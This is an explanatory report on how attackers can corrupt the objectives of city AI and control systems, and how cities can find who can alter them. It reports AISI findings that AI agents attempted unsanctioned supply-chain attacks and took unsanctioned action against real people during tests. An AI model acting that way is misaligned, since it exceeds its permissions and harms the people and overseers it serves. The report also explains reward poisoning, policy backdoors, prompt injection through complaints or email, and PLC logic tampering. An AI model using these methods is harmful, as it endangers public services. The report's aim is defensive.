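# Cyberattacks on the Objectives of City-Scale AI Systems: Detection, Removal and Harm

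## What it means to corrupt the objective of a city's automated system

Many city services depend on software that decides what a piece of equipment does next, or who gets attention first, without a person approving each step. Such systems time traffic signals, run the pumps and valves of water plants, rank emergency calls, and pick which restaurants, buildings or benefit claims an official will examine. Each has an *objective*, which is what its owner built it to achieve. The objective may be expressed as a rule, a target value, a number to maximise or a written instruction. An attacker who changes it makes the system work towards something its owner did not approve. The service can keep running after the change, with signals still cycling and ambulances still leaving the station.

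A *corrupted objective* is one that somebody has changed in this way without authority. Authority here means approval, not access, so an engineer with a valid password who rewrites a rule without permission has corrupted the objective. A council that lawfully adopts a bad rule has made a mistake, but it has not corrupted the objective, and the remedies are political.

### From data to rule to action

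Water control is the clearest example of this sequence. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on computers that run physical equipment, divides such a system into loops. In each loop, a sensor sends a measurement, such as the level in a tank, to a controller. The controller uses the measurement, a control algorithm and a *setpoint* (the value at which the process should stay) to work out a command, which it sends to a valve or a motor. The controller is often a *programmable logic controller* (PLC), a small industrial computer on site. The program that turns its measurements into commands is its *control logic*.

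Some cities now let software set traffic signal timing from live data instead of following a fixed timetable. In San Anselmo, California, a controller installed in August 2025 tracks cars, bicycles, buses and pedestrians at one busy intersection, simulates the traffic up to ten times a second, and picks the most effective timing from a set of allowable signal plans. The controller can optimise for throughput or safety, and it cut the time people spent at the intersection by about 30 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). Shanghai had an AI traffic model working at 360 intersections in January 2026 and planned to reach 1,800 by the end of October, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). If a single model serves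 all of those intersections, any change to it affects the whole network.

In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) simulated a traffic-signal controller for a real intersection in Cologne. Every ten seconds, the controller receives the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time for each of eight lanes. It then chooses one of eight signal phases, none of which gives crossing streams of traffic a green at the same time. The controller learned its rule for choosing through reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to make a number, the *reward*, as large as possible. Training produces a *policy*, which maps each situation to an action.

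Systems for emergency dispatch and for choosing inspections produce a ranked list of people or places instead of moving machinery. The *targeting rule* is the part of an objective that decides whom or what a system acts on, and in what order, and it is nearly the whole objective in these two services. In dispatch, a call-taker records what the caller reports, software turns the record into a priority, and the next free crew goes to the call at the top of the list. For inspections, the software might turn past violations and complaints into a score for each place, and inspectors visit the places with the highest scores.

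### Where the objective sits

Protecting an objective requires knowing where it is stored, which varies by system. Most city systems store theirs in one or more of six places.

| Place | Example in a city system | What an unauthorised change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How much a minute of waiting counts against severity in a dispatch score | Reorder the queue |
| Setpoints | The tank level or chemical dose that a water plant maintains | Hold the process steadily at the wrong value |
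| Control logic | The PLC program that starts pumps and raises alarms | Add, delete or override a step |
| Rewards | The number a signal controller maximises in training | Teach the next version a different aim |
| Model parameters | The trained numbers from which the controller's choices follow | Alter its choices everywhere, or only in selected situations |
| Written instructions | The text telling a language model how to sort residents' complaints | Give one subject or neighbourhood different treatment |

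A setpoint can affect much more than its own controller. NIST describes how a supervisory computer may send setpoints to many controllers in the field, and how one loop's measurement may determine another loop's setpoint. A false value entered near the top of this hierarchy leaves every controller below it working correctly towards the wrong target.

Rewards contain weights of their own, which are easy to overlook. In the controller that Saleh and colleagues simulated, the reward for each interval is

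reward = (fall in waiting time ÷ 200 seconds) + (fall in queue length ÷ 40 vehicles).

The two divisors put seconds and vehicles on a common scale, which looks routine but also determines how much each counts. Removing one vehicle from the queue counts as much as removing five seconds of waiting. Anyone who altered either divisor before training would get a controller with different priorities without changing any other code.

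But the reward matters only while the system is learning. Saleh and colleagues froze the policy before they tested it, so every choice then came from the stored parameters. Rewriting the reward would have had no effect until somebody retrained the model. During training, defenders need to guard against *reward poisoning*, in which an attacker falsifies the rewards so that the system learns a policy the attacker wants. After training, they need to guard the parameter file. A trained model can also carry a *backdoor*. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), a study of such attacks on a real robot, describes a backdoor as hidden behaviour that a trigger activates while the policy otherwise acts normally.

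Nobody can tell that a parameter file is wrong by reading it, as an engineer can with a setpoint on a screen. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, warns that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, models and deployment software. It separately warns that AI systems are hard to audit because their models' decisions are hard to understand. According to the same guidance, predictive models typically work close to the equipment, while large language models typically serve the business side of an organisation. Written instructions are therefore more likely, for now, to control how paperwork is sorted than when valves open.

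A city can only call a change unauthorised if it has a record of what it authorised. The *approved baseline* is the protected record of the rules, models, instructions and settings that the city authorised.

### A dispatch queue as a worked example

A hypothetical dispatch system makes these ideas concrete. It handles 1,000 calls a day, 100 of them from one district. Response times have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, so a typical call falls roughly that far from the average. The system ranks waiting calls by a score:

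score = severity + 0.5 × minutes waiting.

Call A, from the district, has severity 6 and has waited 4 minutes, so it scores 6 + 2 = 8. Call B, from elsewhere, has severity 5 and has waited 5 minutes, so it scores 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. The next crew goes to A.

Now an attacker adds a term that subtracts 1 from the score of every call from A's district. A drops to 7, B stays at 7.5, and the crew goes to B. Each minute of waiting adds half a point, so a call from the district must wait two minutes longer than an equally severe call elsewhere to reach the same place in the queue.

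Calls from the district stay in the same order relative to each other, and so do calls from outside it. A district call falls behind an outside call only if it was ahead by less than one point (a lead of exactly one point becomes a tie). A cardiac arrest with a severity far above everything else still goes first, wherever it happens. On a quiet night, with a free crew for every call, the change has no effect.

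The city's average response time barely changes either. If crews reached the district's 100 calls two minutes later on average and reached everybody else no sooner, the average over all 1,000 calls would rise by 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, against a standard deviation of 4 minutes. In practice, the calls that moved ahead in the queue would get help earlier, which would make the increase smaller.

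The attacker could have put B ahead of A without mentioning the district, by raising the weight on waiting from 0.5 to 1.5. A would then score 12 and B 12.5. That edit changes a single number, looks like ordinary tuning, and favours long waits over severity across the whole city. Searching the rule for neighbourhood names would miss it.

### Outages, thefts and false inputs

Most of what the news calls cyberattacks on cities take away a service, or the operators' control of it, without changing an automated system's objective. When Suisun City, California, shut down its network after an attack in August 2026, its dispatchers had to take emergency calls through the county's centre, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California city declares a ‘state of emergency’ after cyberattack on computer systems* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* reports that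 in attacks on water utilities that July, intruders changed PLC passwords to lock operators out and changed network addresses to cut the controllers off, and some utilities had to run their plants by hand for a sustained period. The settings those intruders changed governed who could reach the controllers, not the controllers' objectives.

Data theft copies information without changing the system's objective, but it can prepare for an attack that does. US agencies found altered control logic on programmable logic controllers (PLCs) after intruders had copied the project files that hold the devices' programs, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

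A *falsified input* is harder to tell apart from a corrupted objective, because the outcome can be identical. Suppose the attacker leaves the dispatch formula alone but makes the system record call A's severity as 5. A then scores 5 + 2 = 7, the same score as under the corrupted rule, and B goes first. Because the rule is intact, comparing it with the approved baseline would reveal no change, and reinstalling it would not help. The city would have to find the false records and whoever was producing them. Saleh and colleagues simulated an attack of this kind, in which fake vehicle reports distorted a controller's decisions without changing its policy.

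The distinction between feeding a system false data and altering the system itself is less clear when the system learns. False data mislead a trained and frozen controller for as long as they keep arriving, but they can change the policy of a controller still in training, and that effect remains after the data stop. An attacker can also combine false data with direct changes to the system. The incidents that NIST says operators should expect include inaccurate information sent to them to disguise unauthorised changes.

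A city must respond differently to a corrupted objective than to an outage. After an outage, everyone knows the service has failed, and the city has to restore it. A service with a corrupted objective may have been running for weeks before anyone notices, and the city must decide whether to move to *fallback operation*, which means running the service by hand or by a simpler fixed rule while nobody trusts the automated system. The city must also work out the *exposure interval*, the time from when the corrupted objective took effect until it no longer affects any decision. This interval can continue after the repair. For example, if a corrupted rule produced Monday's inspection list and the city restores the rule on Tuesday, the list still determines Thursday's visits unless somebody withdraws it.

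### What keeps working, and what hardware still prevents

Service continues after the objective is corrupted because the objective is usually a small part of the system. Sensors, communications, pumps and displays work the same way whether or not the target is right, and the usual health checks test only whether those parts work, such as whether the controller is online, responding and sending commands. An attacker who wants the change to last has a reason to leave those parts alone. In one US attack described in the FBI advisory, which does not identify the victim as a city, the altered program kept the logic for downstream functions but overrode the instructions that maintained safe operating limits.

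An attacker still cannot cause some outcomes, because a separate device blocks them. The clearest example is the *conflict monitor*, or malfunction management unit, at a signalised intersection. The Mid-America Regional Council's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023) describes it as additional hardware that guards against the controller giving right of way to two conflicting movements. When it detects an unsafe condition, it overrides the controller and puts every signal head into flash. Under the Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual*, this should be an all-red flash. An attacker who commanded crossing greens there would therefore get a flashing red intersection, which slows traffic but is obvious to every driver.

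The monitor checks only for conflicting signals, so it does not stop an attacker from choosing a harmful schedule. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) models this hardware safeguard as a single constraint that the shares of traffic a compromised signal admits from its different approaches must add up to 1. An even split between two roads satisfies that constraint, but so does a split that gives the busier road 0.1 and the other 0.9. The attacker can choose any valid schedule, including the one that causes the most congestion, and the paper notes that an attacker could time it to delay ambulances and fire engines. Two Los Angeles employees allegedly did something similar in 2006, when they set overlong red lights for the critical approaches at four intersections.

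A safeguard offers more protection if it is separate from the program an attacker can edit, as a traffic signal's conflict monitor is, because it is its own piece of hardware. Alarm and shutdown steps written into a PLC's control logic are part of the program being edited, and in the intrusions the FBI describes, the attackers' changes disabled them. Dispatch and inspection have no natural equivalent of the conflict monitor, since no ordering of calls is physically dangerous in the way that two crossing greens are. A city could set its own limit, such as never letting a call above a certain severity wait behind one below it, but subtracting one point from a district would often stay within that limit.

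### What the public record contains

Documented cases exist for two of the six places. The FBI advisory covers changed control logic. For written instructions, the best-known example comes from outside city government. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that in May 2025 xAI attributed its Grok chatbot's unprompted remarks about South Africa to an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt that had bypassed code review.

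The evidence on learned traffic controllers comes from simulation, and little of it concerns objectives. Saleh and colleagues list seven earlier attacks on learning-based or connected-vehicle signal control. Only one works through the reward, while the others falsify the traffic state, vehicle trajectories or vehicle reports.

Two searches in late 2026, one of news coverage and one of research preprints, found no confirmed attack on the objective of a learned system in any city. The closest results, both described in HSToday's *IoT Devices Make Municipal Infrastructure an Easy Target for Cyberattackers*, did not involve a learned objective. In April 2025, intruders replaced the audio messages of crosswalk buttons at a dozen or more intersections in three California cities. In October 2024, a researcher in the Netherlands showed that radio commands could manipulate tens of thousands of traffic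 lights.

Two searches are too few to show that no such attack has happened, and one could also go unnoticed. Unlike ransomware, which becomes public because it stops a service, a corrupted objective leaves the service running, so it is discovered only if somebody compares the system with what its owner approved. According to HSToday, government agencies often cannot produce even a complete inventory of the devices on their networks.

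## Finding who can rewrite the rule directly

The people who can change a city's ambulance dispatch formula usually include more than the few supervisors the city would probably think of first. The formula is stored on a computer, and anyone who controls that computer can change it, even if their job has nothing to do with ambulances.

### Working back from the stored rule

For each place where the system stores part of its objective, such as a weight, a setpoint or a PLC program, the city lists every person, account, program and device that can write to it. The city then adds anyone who could take over an entry on the list, for example by resetting a password or replacing a program. It repeats this step until there is nobody new to add.

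Suppose the hypothetical dispatch system keeps its weight on waiting time, 0.5, in a settings table. Three supervisors can edit the table through the dispatch program. Two database administrators can edit it without opening the program, and the vendor's update service overwrites it with each new release. On the second pass, the city finds four server administrators who can log in as the database administrators, and six help-desk staff who can reset a supervisor's password and then use the account. In total, 3 + 2 + 4 + 6 = 15 employees can change the weight, plus anyone at the vendor who can publish a release.

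The same exercise shows which repairs are worth making. Requiring supervisors to log in with a physical token that the help desk could not replace would cut the list from fifteen names to nine, while requiring them to use longer passwords would not remove anyone.

Investigators need more than names, so each entry should also record whether the person or program can make the change alone, whether they can make it remotely, what record the change leaves, and whether the same account can erase that record. Access for contractors and temporary staff needs an end date, and somebody has to check that the access ended.

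Vendors and their equipment are easy to miss. Many service providers keep a permanent connection to a plant so they can diagnose faults remotely, and the FBI advisory on the 2026 PLC attacks warns that some of these providers may not know about the current threat. In one reported instance, the intruders installed remote-access software on victims' modems, which gave them lasting access through equipment that few people would expect could be used to change a rule.

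Update channels are another common omission. A new release of the dispatch program might arrive with new default weights, which would change the rule without anyone at the city deciding to change it. PLC programs have a similar weak point in their reusable modules, which are blocks of code shared by several parts of a program. Editing one module changes every routine that uses it, and the agencies found that the 2026 intruders had altered such modules.

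### People who already know the system

The best-documented attack on a local government's control system happened more than 25 years ago in Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia. The shire ran 142 sewage pumping stations, each with a small computer that exchanged radio messages with a control centre. The contractor Hunter Watertech had installed the computers. Its site supervisor, Vitek Boden, resigned in December 1999, applied to the council for a job and did not get one. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (2008) that he then drove around the district with a laptop, a two-way radio and one of the contractor's own pump-station computers, sending commands to the stations.

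Boden altered data in the stations, so that pumps stayed off when they should have run and alarms never reached the central computer. He also sent false messages that appeared to come from real stations, and some stations lost contact with the centre. Only part of this was a corrupted objective, and the rest was falsified input and loss of control. The engineers on site had to deal with all three at once.

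An investigator visited station 14, the apparent source of the corrupt messages, and found it working properly, with no sign of tampering. Staff had noticed the faults early but mistook them for installation errors because the control system was new. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the pump settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced by itself.

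Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) explains that the engineers at first had no log of the radio traffic, so they could not see where the changes came from. Once they were recording it, the investigator renumbered station 14 as station 3, so any later message from "station 14" had to be false. He detected the impostor this way on 16 March 2000. The intruder switched to another station's number, and the investigator's own computer briefly lost access to the network.

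The court dated the offences from 9 February to 23 April 2000, a span of 74 days, while Idaho National Laboratory places the first faults in late January. For the last 38 of those days, the engineers knew that a person was responsible. The worst damage, a spill of about 800,000 litres of raw sewage, came ten days after they found out. They could not quickly shut Boden out, because the stations acted on messages from anyone with the right equipment and a plausible station number. Police stopped his car on the night of the last intrusion and found the equipment inside. The number of faults did not return to normal until October, and the council and the contractor together spent more than A$676,000.

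Boden had never worked for the council, so a list of its employees would not have included him. The list needed to cover the former staff and the equipment of the contractor, Hunter Watertech. The serial number of the pump-station computer in Boden's car showed that it should have been in the company's possession. Witnesses testified that the intruder knew the system in more detail than the council's own technicians were likely to.

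At the trial, Boden's defence pointed to messages identical to the incriminating ones but sent from other addresses, and argued that a malfunction could explain them all. Engineers replied that maintenance staff had sent the other messages with the same configuration program while trying to undo the damage. If a city records changes without recording who made them, it will have the same difficulty telling an attack from a repair.

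On 21 August 2006, during a labour dispute, two traffic engineers employed by the city of Los Angeles got into the computer system that controlled its signals and interfered with four intersections. Both later pleaded guilty to illegally accessing a city computer.

Published accounts differ on what the engineers did to the signals. Olivarez-Giles, in *Traffic engineers admit hacking*, follows the district attorney's office in reporting that they disconnected four signal control boxes and that the signals were down. Automotive Fleet's *Engineers Hacked L.A. Traffic System as Part of Labor Protest* (2009) quotes the Los Angeles Times, whose unnamed sources described extremely long red lights on the most congested approaches, with traffic backing up at the airport and around the civic centre. The difference matters because overlong reds would be a change to the system's objective rather than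 an outage. Both accounts could be partly right if "disconnecting" a box meant cutting it off from the central computer while it kept running its own timing, but neither gives enough detail to settle this.

If the long-red account is correct, the signals kept cycling and nothing would have triggered a conflict monitor. Drivers would have noticed the long reds within minutes. Nobody reported an accident, and the signals took four days to return to full operation. In a common version of the story, the engineers also locked their managers out, which would help explain the delay, but that detail is in neither account.

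Los Angeles anticipated the risk and tried to block access during the dispute, but the engineers got in anyway, according to Automotive Fleet. Closing an account removes one path to the rule, and the people who run a system every day tend to know others. Working back from the rule is a way to find those paths before a dispute starts.

### Outsiders with an engineer's tools

In the 2026 attacks on US programmable logic controllers (PLCs), an Iranian-affiliated group looked for PLCs exposed to the internet and connected to them with the manufacturers' own programming software, which it ran on rented servers abroad. IT-Online's *Nation-state attackers target US water systems* (2026) reports that attackers also used internet-facing devices to get into water utilities in Minnesota and other states that July.

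According to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the group's traffic resembled an engineer's normal session because the group used ordinary engineering software. Unit 42 also found that the group had spent 18 months preparing the servers and software, which suggests that the whole operation was not easy, even though the entry points were simple.

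The downstream equipment could keep working as usual at the victim whose altered program overrode the safe operating limits. Across the campaign, the intruders disabled shutdown and alarm logic and put false data on operators' screens. An operator could therefore see a normal display and get no alarm while the process became unsafe.

The agencies learned of these changes by working with the victims, and the FBI advisory gives no dates for the altered program at that one site. The campaign as a whole ran from at least March 2026. In an earlier campaign, starting in November 2023, a related group compromised at least 75 US devices and replaced their valid control logic with its own. The agencies were still observing that code in 2026, so some of those devices may have gone more than two years without anyone restoring the right program.

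The strongest single defence against this route is a physical switch, which some controllers have. In the "run" position, it prevents remote changes to the program, so only people who can open the cabinet remain on the list. The agencies recommend leaving the switch in that position once the owner has checked that the controller holds the right program.

The Stuxnet malware had already used false readings to hide an attack on controllers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It changed the speed of uranium centrifuges while playing recorded normal values back to the monitoring system. The plant's controllers had no internet connection, so the malware probably arrived on removable drives or contractors' computers, and both belong on a city's list. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 while examining a customer's malfunctioning computer. By then, the malware had been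 spreading for at least a year.

### Instructions that a language model follows

If a system uses a language model, its rule may be a paragraph of plain English, which someone can change without knowing about pumps or programming. A public example is xAI's Grok chatbot, which answers users on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited Grok's *system prompt*, the text a model receives before each user's question. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

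Grok kept answering promptly and in its usual format, but users who asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of a streaming service received remarks about violence against white South Africans. A New York Times reporter documented the pattern the same day and other outlets confirmed it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI had restored the earlier prompt by 16 May, so the change lasted about two days at most.

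The change was easy to notice because it affected unrelated conversations, and those conversations were public. A change to a city's complaint sorter would be harder to notice. If somebody added a line telling it to treat reports of damp from one housing estate as low priority, every other complaint would be sorted as before. Because the complaints aren't public, no single resident would see enough of them to find the pattern.

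xAI's review did not stop the edit. An approval step takes people off the list only if the software refuses changes that lack approval. A written policy takes nobody off. Afterwards xAI promised stricter checks and a monitoring team working around the clock, and it began publishing its prompts so that outsiders could see each alteration.

Publication also matters here because "unauthorised" was xAI's own description. The company had given a similar explanation in February 2025, blaming an employee for a prompt change that shielded President Trump and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, from criticism. Without a dated record of what xAI had approved, nobody outside the company could check either account.

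Guarding the prompt is not enough. In April 2025, tests showed Grok had stopped repeating some of its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or an adjustment to the model's outputs. Whatever the cause, a city that uses a hosted model needs to list the people at the vendor who can retrain it, filter its answers or replace it with another version.

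Language models add a route that PLCs do not have. A model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can confuse the two. Security researchers call deliberately exploiting this confusion *prompt injection*. A resident might write in a complaint that the sorter should mark it urgent, and the sorter might comply. If the model can only label complaints, the damage is small and limited to that complaint, and the attack resembles a falsified input more than a corrupted objective.

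The problem is worse when the model is an *AI agent*, meaning it can act through other software. Suppose the city lets an agent apply routine tuning requests to the dispatch table. The agent can then change the 0.5, and so can anyone who can give it text to read, which could be anyone at all if it reads incoming email.

An agent may also do things that nobody asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. AISI has also disclosed an incident in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test of their hacking skills. Hacking tests differ greatly from the work of a clerk's agent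 that adjusts settings, so they give little idea of how often such an agent would misbehave. But they are a reason for a city to let an agent propose a rule change and have a person apply it.

### Insiders and outsiders

An insider starts with most of what an attacker needs. Boden had the software, the addresses and two years' experience of the system, and the Los Angeles engineers knew which intersections to disrupt to do the most harm. An insider's change looks like ordinary work because it is made with the same program. Outsiders have to gain access and then learn how the process runs. The 2026 group copied the controllers' project files before changing them. But outsiders can attack many cities at once, and they are often beyond the reach of local police.

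Both insider cases followed a grievance and ended in a conviction, but they may not be typical. Boden's pump failures and the traffic disruption in Los Angeles were easy to see. An engineer with no known grievance who lowered a district's score by one point would be much less likely to appear in a court record.

In practice the two categories overlap. Boden had an insider's knowledge but no authority. The dispatch program cannot distinguish an outsider using a supervisor's stolen password from the supervisor. Checking that the user is valid will therefore stop neither kind of attacker. Requiring a second person to approve each change can stop both, provided that neither a lone engineer nor an intruder with an administrator's powers can supply both approvals.

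### How AI has changed the cost of getting in

AI has begun to reduce the outsider's disadvantage. In January 2026, an unidentified attacker who relied heavily on Anthropic's model Claude broke into the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, according to SecurityWeek's account of an investigation by the security firm Dragos. The attacker then tried to cross from the office network to the plant. IANS Research's *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Target Mexican Water Utility, Researchers Say* (2026) describes this as an attempt to guess the password of one system that connected the two, and the guesses failed. That outcome did not depend on the quality of the AI, and a weaker password might have let the attacker through.

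Attackers have also used AI to target controllers directly. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency and other agencies warned about AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens PLCs and disguised as legitimate monitoring tools (NSA, 2026). The activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attack, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI. The scripts used software libraries that can write to a controller as well as read from it, so a tool approved "for monitoring" may belong on the list of things that can change the rule.

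A test by AISI gives the clearest evidence of how much effort an attack takes. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, the institute reported that two had. The task was to gain administrator control of the Windows machines in the network's research section. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

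The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Those figures, from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), come with several conditions that favoured the models:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automated protection software was running, but no human or AI defender was there to respond to the intrusion.
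- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security patches.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login.

The price also leaves out what an attacker would spend to get that far into a real network. However, AISI expected that larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

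According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British organisations' networks unaided. The second remark probably matters more to a small city with nobody watching its network at night, since the absence of defenders may be the test's most realistic condition for such a city.

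Models improved quickly over the year. AISI reported that in April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI network, which was small and weakly defended, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The safeguards that were disabled are a real barrier for now, because an outsider cannot simply switch them off in a model that runs on OpenAI's computers. They are a much weaker barrier in open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify those. In mid-2026, AISI found that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in hacking skill, and Haigh expects open models comparable to the Astra pair during 2027.

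An intruder with administrator control of office computers has not yet changed a rule. In the dispatch example, the intruder would have the same access as the four server administrators, who are one step from the settings table. To change a pump's program, the intruder would also need a path to the controller and some understanding of the process. There is less evidence on that, but it points the same way. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

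techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports that the NCSC, in its review of the year to August 2026, found that no use of AI it had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88 percent of incidents among large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, a phishing message, misuse of a valid account, or a remote service. A list built by working back from the rule should already contain all four. A town could once justify leaving an entry open by assuming that nobody would spend weeks of skilled work on a place its size, but that assumption is no longer safe now that a run costs $168.

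### Routes, access and traces

The traces below are useful only if the city keeps its logs where the intruder cannot edit them. Maroochy Shire had no such log when its faults began.

| Route to the rule | Access it needs | Traces it can leave | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's own account | A valid login and knowledge of the system | A named login and a change record that look like routine work | Los Angeles, 2006 |
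| Former contractor's equipment | A compatible device, its software and a plausible address | Messages under a false identity; equipment missing from stock | Maroochy Shire, 2000 |
| Vendor's remote connection | The vendor's account, or control of a modem | Session records at the vendor and on the modem | Modems in the 2026 PLC campaign |
| Controller on the open internet | Its network address and the maker's programming software | Connections from unfamiliar hosts; a program that differs from the approved one | 2026 PLC campaign |
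| Removable drive or visiting laptop | Somebody to carry it inside, knowingly or not | Files on the engineering computer; possibly nothing on operators' screens | Stuxnet |
| Software update | Control of the vendor's release process or the city's update server | A new version, which may look entirely normal | Hypothetical dispatch vendor |
| Administrator control of the office network | A foothold inside and a path to the server that holds the rule | Unusual logins and password activity, if anybody is watching | AISI's simulated network, 2026 |
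| Edit to a language model's instructions | Permission to publish the text, or a way round the review | Version history; strange answers if the edit is clumsy | Grok, 2025 |
| AI agent with write access | A way to put text in front of the agent, or an error by the agent itself | The agent's action log and the message it acted on | Hypothetical tuning agent |

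## Finding how a learning system can be steered through rewards, training data and sensors

A learning system can go wrong even if nobody edits its stored rules, because its behaviour also depends on the rewards and examples it learns from and the sensor readings it receives once it is running. The people who control these may include suppliers, residents and passing drivers who have never had a login. As well as tracing who can edit the rules, a city therefore needs a second list for each learning system, of everyone who can influence what it learns or measures.

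*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys research from 2021 to 2025 and sorts attacks by what the attacker disturbs: the state the system observes, its actions, its rewards or the model itself. An attack on the rewards or the model changes the system's policy, but false observations may leave it intact.

### Poisoning the reward

Who can falsify a controller's reward depends on where the controller learns. A controller that keeps learning after installation has to calculate its reward from street detectors, so anyone who can falsify the detector data can falsify the reward. If it learns in a simulator, whoever supplies or runs the simulator can falsify the reward.

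Most research on reward poisoning has shown that a particular attack works, which doesn't tell a city whether its own controller is vulnerable. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, ICML machine-learning conference, 2026) gives a test that separates vulnerable systems from resistant ones within one mathematical class.

In this model, a learner goes through T episodes, where T is large. For a traffic signal, an episode might be one morning peak. The attacker wants the learner to follow a *target policy*, which specifies an action for each situation, and can replace any reward before the learner receives it. The size of the attack is the total size of these changes, so reporting a reward of 0.7 as 0.4 adds 0.3.

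An attack counts as efficient if the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T, and the share of episodes in which the learner departs from the target policy shrinks toward zero. If tampering grew with the square root of T, for example, it might total 100 units after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the average per episode would fall from 0.01 to 0.001.

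The class of systems is the *linear Markov decision process*. A Markov decision process is a standard model of repeated decisions where the chance of each next situation depends only on the present situation and the chosen action. In the linear version, a list of numbers called *features* describes each combination of situation and action. The reward and the chance of each next situation are both weighted sums of these features. The weights that determine the reward are the parameters that the attacker wants the learner to get wrong.

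The test searches for false reward parameters that put the target policy ahead by the largest possible gap, ε, under three conditions:

1. In every situation that the target policy reaches, the value of the target action must exceed the value of every other action by at least ε. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the rewards that follow if the system then keeps to the target policy.
2. The reward for the target action must stay at its true value.
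3. The false parameters must stay within a fixed size limit.

This search is a *convex* problem, meaning it has no false peaks where the search could get stuck, so standard software can find the largest ε. An attack that needs little tampering exists exactly when this ε is positive. At zero, the attacker can achieve at most a tie, which does not push the learner to settle on the target.

The second condition limits how much tampering the attack needs. The attacker tampers only when the learner does something other than what the attacker wants. Any competent learning algorithm gradually abandons actions that seem worse, so the tampering becomes rare.

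Two small cases have opposite answers. Suppose a traffic signal has two timing plans, A and B. In each episode the learning system chooses one of them, and the choice has no effect on the next episode. The attacker wants it to choose B.

In the first case, each plan has its own feature, so the controller's estimate for A does not affect its estimate for B. The true rewards are 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. The attacker reports A's reward as 0.4 and leaves B's unchanged, which puts B ahead by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Because this gap is positive, the system is vulnerable. The attacker has to lower the reported reward by 0.3 each time the controller uses A. If the controller uses A 200 times in 10,000 episodes and B the rest of the time, these changes total 60. The other 9,800 reward records are true, so an auditor should look most closely at the options that the controller has abandoned.

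In the second case, the two plans share one feature. For example, the feature could be the share of the waiting queue that a plan clears, which is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. If the true parameter, the value of clearing the whole queue, is 0.8, the true rewards are 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. To leave B's reward unchanged, the false parameter θ′ must satisfy 0.5 × θ′ = 0.4, so θ′ = 0.8, which is the true value. A's reward is then still 0.8, and the gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The attacker cannot make B look better than A while leaving B's reward unchanged, so no attack can succeed with little total change to the rewards.

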